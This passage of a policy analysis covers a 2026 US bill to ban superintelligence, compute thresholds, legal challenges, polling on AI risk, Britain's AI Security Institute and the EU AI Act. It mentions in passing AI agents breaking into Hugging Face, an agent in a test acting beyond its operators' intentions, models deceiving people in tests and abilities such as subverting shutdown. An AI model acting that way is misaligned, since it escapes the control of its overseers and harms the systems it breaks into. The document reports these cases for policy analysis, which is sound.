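Their evidence on biology is weaker. They said that AI had recently created new viruses, and inferred that it could help make a weapon that kills tens of millions. They may have meant the viruses that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in 2025, which infect bacteria, not people. Making a human pathogen that spreads well would be much harder.

The sponsors also complained that none of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their own promises. Each company had said at some point that it would stop or pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model. The complaint was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, though it had resumed its largest planned run by the time of the announcement.

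### What the bill would forbid

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, first defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that ordinary chatbots already met that standard. By 23 September the system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of destroying or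 disempowering humanity, or of overthrowing the US government.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and this second prohibition may matter sooner. These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input.

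The ban on precursors would write an if-then commitment into law. The list of precursors includes two of Karnofsky's tripwires, help with weapons and automated AI research, but the bill would make these abilities illegal instead of requiring safeguards. Read literally, the ban might already cover many models, because researchers have shown current ones deceiving people in tests. A workable version would have to define how much deception or help with a weapon is too much.

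The pause would apply to "advanced" AI. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a number that does not appear in the sponsors' one-page summary. The pause would end once a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need the department's approval before deploying it. The department would monitor models during development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

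The pause would probably last years rather than months, because the new department would have to hire experts and then write rules on a subject with few settled standards. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, was formed mostly from existing agencies. The length of the pause would also depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head. The president could end the pause early by having the department issue lenient rules, or prolong it for as long as the courts allowed.

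Individuals who broke the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves it and cancels its charter.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for something "more measured". By late November both bills were still in committee. Much milder bills risk a veto, and this one would almost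 certainly be vetoed. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was using the word as his new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant it as the bill defines it, but he clearly opposes a pause.

### How many models exceed 10²⁵ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta published and is almost four times the threshold.

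OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for GPT-4, which it finished training in 2022, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill's threshold is about half that, so the 2026 pause would begin at nearly the same level as the one proposed in 2023. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by the middle of 2025, and the total can only have grown since. If the pause covers only new training, people could go on using those models, but every leading company would have to stop work on its next one.

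The pause would not have stopped some capable models. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the R1 model that impressed Newsom's panel, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation puts its training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Evo 2, one of the models the Stanford and Arc researchers used to design their viruses, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴. Only the ban on precursors could stop small but dangerous models.

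SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Senate bill of that name uses the same threshold and would require federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A lower threshold covers more companies but misses fewer models as training becomes more efficient. That trade-off makes more sense for disclosure, which places little burden on companies, than for a complete halt.

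### Can anyone test for superintelligence?

Most of Brookings's objections to the 2023 letter also apply to the 2026 bill. One was that nobody could clearly define the forbidden work. The pause mostly avoids this problem by counting operations, which a company can estimate before training begins. For the ban, a company can't know in advance whether a model will exceed people across most domains, and testing it afterwards wouldn't settle the matter because a poor score doesn't rule out an ability. Supporters could answer that the review process would catch dangerous abilities long before a model became superintelligent. That is reasonable if those abilities appear gradually, but then the review would provide most of the protection, and the ban would mainly add a statement of purpose and a severe penalty.

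Brookings also doubted that the government could detect violations without a whistleblower, because computing power is easy to obtain and has countless legitimate uses. That was too pessimistic for training on this scale. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of them about a month. Few organisations have that many chips, and those that do leave a trail of purchases and electricity bills. Detection gets harder if a company spreads the work across many sites or finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation.

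### Lost benefits and no force abroad

A pause would delay benefits as well as dangers. Brookings lists drug development, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, along with cheaper access to education and legal services. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, supports his point to some extent, since it took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The pause would have a greater effect on teaching and legal advice, where the benefits depend on general-purpose models, though people could presumably keep using the ones they have. How much they would lose depends on how long the department took, and the sponsors have given no estimate of that.

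An American pause would not bind other countries, and Brookings expected foreign developers to gain know-how and jobs from it. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, and legislators in Britain have proposed their own ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). But the American pause would start without waiting for others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said early in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Sanders's office presented these remarks as support for a halt, although the bill does not include their condition. The strength of this objection depends mostly on China.

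### Does the government have the authority?

According to Brookings, no federal or state body had clear legal authority in 2023 to stop companies from training large models. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 did not change this, since it covered only finished models. Congress could grant that authority by statute under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Training a model that costs tens of millions of dollars and serves customers in every state should fall well within that power.

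The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It protects the right to receive information, and Brookings sees a good but untested argument that this includes a right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. Even if courts accepted that argument, the government could still regulate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A rule about what models can do to computer networks might survive for the same reason.

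Stopping researchers from publishing their methods would be much harder to defend. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. In 1979 the US government used that law to win a temporary order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. AI research has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons design, and much of it is already public.

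The bill could also fail on procedural grounds. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and "most domains" is a vague basis for sending an engineer to prison for 20 years. Since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the department could not count on fixing the definition later. Constitutional due process also requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something in which the company has a legal interest. Congress would therefore need to specify whether a developer acquires that interest in its model when it submits a plan, finishes training or receives approval. These problems do not rule out a pause, but they favour one based on a numerical threshold over one based on the word "superintelligence".

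### Voters restrict data centres

While the ban was in committee, many communities placed binding limits on the data centres where companies train and run AI. In the November elections, voters considered about 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes, who relies on tracking cited by Tom's Hardware. Other counts say more than 40 passed. That is close to Landes's total for all measures on the ballot, so the higher figure probably includes measures other than the restrictions voters approved, and 33 is the safer number to use.

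The main complaints were about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Texas's pause on grid approvals also had more to do with power supply than with what models can do. These campaigns have brought together people who agree on little else. For example, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose data centres.

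A company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another, so the local measures probably raise the cost of AI development more than they limit it. Delays in connecting to a state's grid are harder to avoid, though a developer can generate its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Neither kind of restriction distinguishes a data centre that trains a dangerous model from one that stores photographs. Sanders's March bill would have used the same opposition to press for an AI safety law, by keeping construction frozen until Congress passed one. The local measures contain no such condition, and a developer that pays for its own power and builds quietly enough could resolve most of the complaints behind them without changing its models.

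## What evidence does to the views of lawmakers and voters

The voters who restricted data centres in November were mostly concerned about noise and electricity bills. It is less clear how people respond to evidence that AI models can do dangerous things. Researchers have studied parts of that question with state legislators, local officials and voters.

### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed each office one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control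 emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link for more material or signed up for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. (In a later article for general readers, they put the figure for stories at 30%.) They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. Offices engaged equally with the ethical and economic versions, whatever the legislator's party. Stories and expert information both worked better in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

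These are relative increases. If 10 in every 100 control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would mean about 13 in 100. A click also doesn't show what the reader concluded, and a legislator who wanted to attract AI companies had as much reason to open the fact sheet as one who wanted to restrict them. The experiment did not measure votes or support for any bill, and the emails were not about models that could hack networks or help build weapons.

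Researchers at Penn State found something similar when they emailed legislators fact sheets about substance use. In five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, legislators were more likely to engage when the sender told a personal story, according to *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025). But the team measured opens, clicks and replies, so this too is evidence about attention.

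Attention and even concern can grow without any change in support for a policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from someone in the future, in some cases the parent's own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. Parents reading about the climate differ greatly from legislators reading about AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that clicks predict votes.

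Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer to measuring what legislators support. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who hadn't. The think tank presented his work as an optimistic account in which policymakers follow informed expertise. This is encouraging for people who want to brief legislators on AI, though few state bills face opponents as rich as the AI companies.

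### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and asked 504 the same questions a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). In 2022, officials were almost evenly split over whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive or negative. In 2023, 55% expected it to be negative and 22% positive.

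With samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of up to about 6 points, but not 18. The cause of the rise is much harder to establish. Every official lived through the same year, so there is no comparison group that never heard of ChatGPT. That year, OpenAI also released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to regulate his industry. The officials who agreed to answer questions about AI in 2023 may also have been more worried about it than those who agreed in 2022. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences.

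They still think it is reasonable to expect more jumps in support as AI advances. But ChatGPT was a popular product, not a demonstration of danger, and many officials may have been thinking about jobs, privacy or misinformation. More of them favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%) than rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). Only 30% felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, so officials' views may change easily, in either direction.

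### The missing experiment

No known randomised study has shown officials real results from dangerous capability evaluations and then measured how far they would restrict AI. Researchers could run one by adapting Zelizer's method. They would brief one group of legislators on a test result, such as Mythos Preview's complete takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A second group would hear an equally long argument that AI may become dangerous, with no test results, and a third would hear about AI with no mention of danger.

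The researchers would then ask all the participating legislators which of the five degrees of restriction they supported, and track the bills they sponsored and voted for. The researchers should also ask about military and defensive uses, since a question about restriction alone would miss legislators who responded to the danger by wanting more such models.

The hard part would be finding enough participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%, a study needs about 390 people in each group, so three groups would require nearly a sixth of all state legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey on AI for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, but only 129 offices took part. A study that split 129 participants into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

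Zelizer needed fewer people because each legislator heard about some bills and not others. That design wouldn't work as well here, since proof that a model is dangerous would probably affect a legislator's view of every AI bill. An experiment on local officials would be more practical, though they don't vote on laws about frontier models. Hatz and colleagues recruited about 500 local officials at a time, enough to detect a difference of 12 or 13 points between two groups.

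### A real incident in front of focus groups

The research closest to this comparison involved voters. Engagious, a research firm, held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and mid-August 2026. The sessions were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to register their reaction as they listen to a message.

In July, the script Engagious tested argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). By August, the details of the Hugging Face break-in were public, and Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of what the agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.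 Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

This supports the idea that a real event persuades people who distrust experts, but the firm also changed other things. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have made the August script more convincing. The published summary names no client and gives no number of participants, and its main message is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", which would suit a client campaigning for them. Focus groups can show how people reason and which arguments they find silly, but they are too small and too far from a random sample to show how many conservatives a story would win over.

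The July participants also supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, including government testing, incident reports, a kill switch and tighter export controls on chips. The break-in made the danger more believable, but even participants who did not worry about catastrophe supported the policies. None of the six would have limited AI development in the United States, so the groups' answers do not show whether a frightening incident makes people willing to accept a pause.

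### How support changes with the question

National polling also found strong support for rules before the break-ins. On 10 and 11 June, almost six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours government oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question did not specify how the switch would work or what it would cost, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements put to them. The institute learned more by making voters choose between two policies:

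| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

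The rest were not sure. The ban would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, much like the pause that Sanders and Casar later proposed. Advocates could truthfully cite 63% support for the ban, and opponents 21%. Most voters seem to want rules and to accept a ban only if the alternative is no rules at all.

Summaries can mislead in the same way. The institute calls overriding state AI laws the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal legislation, and many of them might accept a federal law that replaced state laws. Only 20% want states to keep setting their own rules with no such limit.

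The institute's exact percentages deserve some caution because it recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. In its survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, but two polls with randomly recruited panels found younger people more negative. In one, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain the reversal. The gaps between results for the institute's different question wordings are more reliable than the percentages themselves, since any fault in the sample affects every wording.

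The other randomly recruited panel belongs to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which polled 2,140 adults with the Associated Press in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Thinking that AI is developing too fast doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and a smaller share favoured slowing it down in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month. In that poll, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, 13% said it would be bad, and almost a third were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Few people want to go further than slowing down, as the full headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) indicates: Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

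Many more people object to superintelligence. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building it, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Because of that condition, the 82% can include both people who would welcome safe superintelligence and people who never want it.

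It is hard to tell how much the break-ins changed public opinion, because pollsters mostly asked different questions before and after them. Reuters and Ipsos had repeated one question since March. The share of people who thought AI was harming society peaked at 39% in September, but it had been 36% in August, and a 3-point change could be sampling error. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same week, suggests a bigger shift. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties were much closer on the off switch in June, at 88% and 83%, so they will agree more when pollsters ask about control than when they ask about danger.

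### Why large majorities may not produce a law

In October nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves (Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026)). Trump had signed the voluntary accord with the companies about a week before the poll began. He could ignore that majority partly because few people seem to vote on the issue. The November exit poll probably overstated its importance, as Wiblin's more cautious ranking suggests. Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

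The concern is also broad rather than intense. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 17% called it extremely bad, and half said it was good for them personally. People worried more about familiar harms than about the largest ones. While 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

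About 8 in 10 adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A legislator can therefore respond to the public's worry without restricting frontier models, for example by funding a retraining programme.

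Distrust of government may weaken support for the strictest measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey that people were more likely to support both slowing and banning AI if they saw it as riskier or trusted the government more. These are correlations, and people who already want regulation may be more inclined to see AI as risky. But if trust does affect support, convincing people of the danger won't be enough when they doubt that officials can handle it. In the August focus groups, one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some liberals wanted the rules but expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly.

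Opponents of a strict bill are much better organised than its supporters. A few companies would bear most of the cost and can pay people to follow every amendment, while the benefit is spread across the public. Congressional aides often misjudge what their constituents want, and contact with interest groups can make this worse. Lobbying can also work without changing voters' views, as when a phone call from Sacks stopped the May executive order.

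Opposition also grows as proposals get stricter. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI bills that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022, when the subject was new and neither party had a fixed position. Legislators from both parties could agree on mild measures, often with advice from academics both sides trusted. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists began to coordinate and the debate moved to tougher rules. Illinois still passed its audit law almost unanimously in 2026, but that law leaves companies free to decide what they release.

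Majority support for "mandatory standards" doesn't determine how strict the standards should be. A legislator who votes to make companies publish safety frameworks can claim to have done what 78% of voters wanted. Few of those voters will know that SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases and that SB 53 does not, though the companies that lobbied on both bills do.

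## Britain and the European Union

Most American voters want mandatory safety standards for AI, but Trump never promised them any. Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and it won that July's election with a majority of more than 150 seats. The new government inherited the leading state body for testing dangerous capabilities. By early December 2026 it had still not introduced a bill to regulate these companies. The European Union, by contrast, agreed on binding rules for the most capable models in December 2023, when researchers had little evidence that any of them were dangerous.

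### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff test new models, often before release, to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they show signs that they could escape human control. They also look for ways past the models' safeguards and tell the developers what they find. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the institute's budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year.

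The institute has produced some of the best independent evidence of dangerous AI capabilities, including the test in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of about fivefold a year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

But the institute relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 some of that access lapsed. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The institute said in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government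 and the companies, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain could have passed a law making testing a condition of selling a model there, but an American company might then have had to choose between the British market and the White House's request.

### The promised bill

The government weakened the promise within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its programme, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills included none on AI. Nine days later, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2024), stressed that the country must not miss AI's economic opportunities.

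That November Kyle said a bill would come within a year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could write a broader bill also covering copyright. Musicians and authors were then fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission, and the House of Lords had repeatedly held up another bill over the issue.

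In Parliament, ministers gave different reasons. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, answered a question about regulation by saying that the government did not speculate on future legislation and that ministers preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). In practice, the medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records two later answers. In February a minister responded to concerns about superintelligence by citing more than 30 recent tests by the institute, and in July another answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and the institute's work.

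Regulation at the point of use can do little about an agent that breaks out of a test, because the agent is not yet in use. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that all the incidents of that summer had begun in testing or development. One occurred during the institute's own test, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. An agent did things its operators had not intended, and the institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Narayan accepted that if capabilities outran the means of controlling them, the risk to public safety and national security could be significant, but his update contained no bill on frontier models. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. That could equally be an argument for legally requiring developers to adopt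 those practices.

The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban anyway (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 14 September Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

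The most detailed demand came on 18 November from a House of Commons committee on which Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This regulator could delay or forbid a release and pause high-risk training, so its powers would extend to the fifth step of the scale. Governments usually reply to such reports within two months.

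### Better defences instead of new duties

Ministers used the institute's findings mainly to prepare the country for attacks. In September Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that can respond when AI agents get out of control. The institute was also to supply evidence for possible changes to the government's cybersecurity standards. In October he said two pilot schemes had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

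In the same speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the proposed incident reports might come only from the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack, and not from the AI companies.

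On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham. It said that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement much closer. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

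Burnham clearly took the evidence seriously. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his response, which included a cabinet committee on AI with him as chair and a plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, already before Parliament, that would make providers of services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, so the bill addressed an immediate problem. But it would do little about the danger described in the institute's letter, which comes from how companies develop their models.

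### How ChatGPT changed the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft was a product-safety law with strict rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but no duties for general-purpose models. The member states had started to discuss such models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week after the release, they adopted a position that left the Commission to work out the requirements for these models later.

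ChatGPT made that approach look inadequate because one model could now power thousands of products whose makers could not inspect it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of these models. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, hoping to protect young companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The December compromise put the heaviest duties on the developers of a small top tier of models.

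The negotiators had scientists' warnings and OpenAI's own account of its early tests on GPT-4, but far weaker evidence than was available in 2026. A month after the deal, RAND and OpenAI published trials that found AI models gave little or no help with biological attacks. The Parliament still approved the Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. Lawmakers had changed the Act because ChatGPT's popularity showed how widely people would use a single model, although it had not been shown to be capable of anything catastrophic.

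### What the developers must do

The Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders and Casar pause. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. This answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since officials can still apply the strictest duties to a small model that proves dangerous.

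The developer of such a model has four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. For instance, companies that signed it have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

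The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit applies, which relative to revenue is at least 15 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

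Most of these duties belong at the second step of the scale, required disclosure or audit, but the Commission's power to withdraw a model belongs at the fourth. That power was written for the purpose, whereas Lutnick had to treat a chat over the internet as an export when he wanted Fable 5 off the market.

### The Omnibus postpones other rules

The EU loosened the AI Act while evidence of danger was growing. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk uses would otherwise have started within a week.

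The break-in came too late to affect the content of the Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. European politicians were then worried about falling behind economically, especially after a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for part of the problem. Dozens of heads of European companies had asked for a two-year delay. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The Trump administration's complaints about European technology rules probably added to the pressure.

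The delay also affected frontier models less than its timing suggests. The duties on models with systemic risk stayed in place, and the Commission's powers over them began on schedule. The postponed rules cover matters such as hiring and credit, where better hacking models make little difference, though they also cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure. The Omnibus also banned AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. Legislators took up that ban after users of xAI's Grok made such images in large numbers early in 2026. The harm had obvious victims, and few companies could defend the business they would lose.

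### The Commission's first cases

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Some requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, while others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

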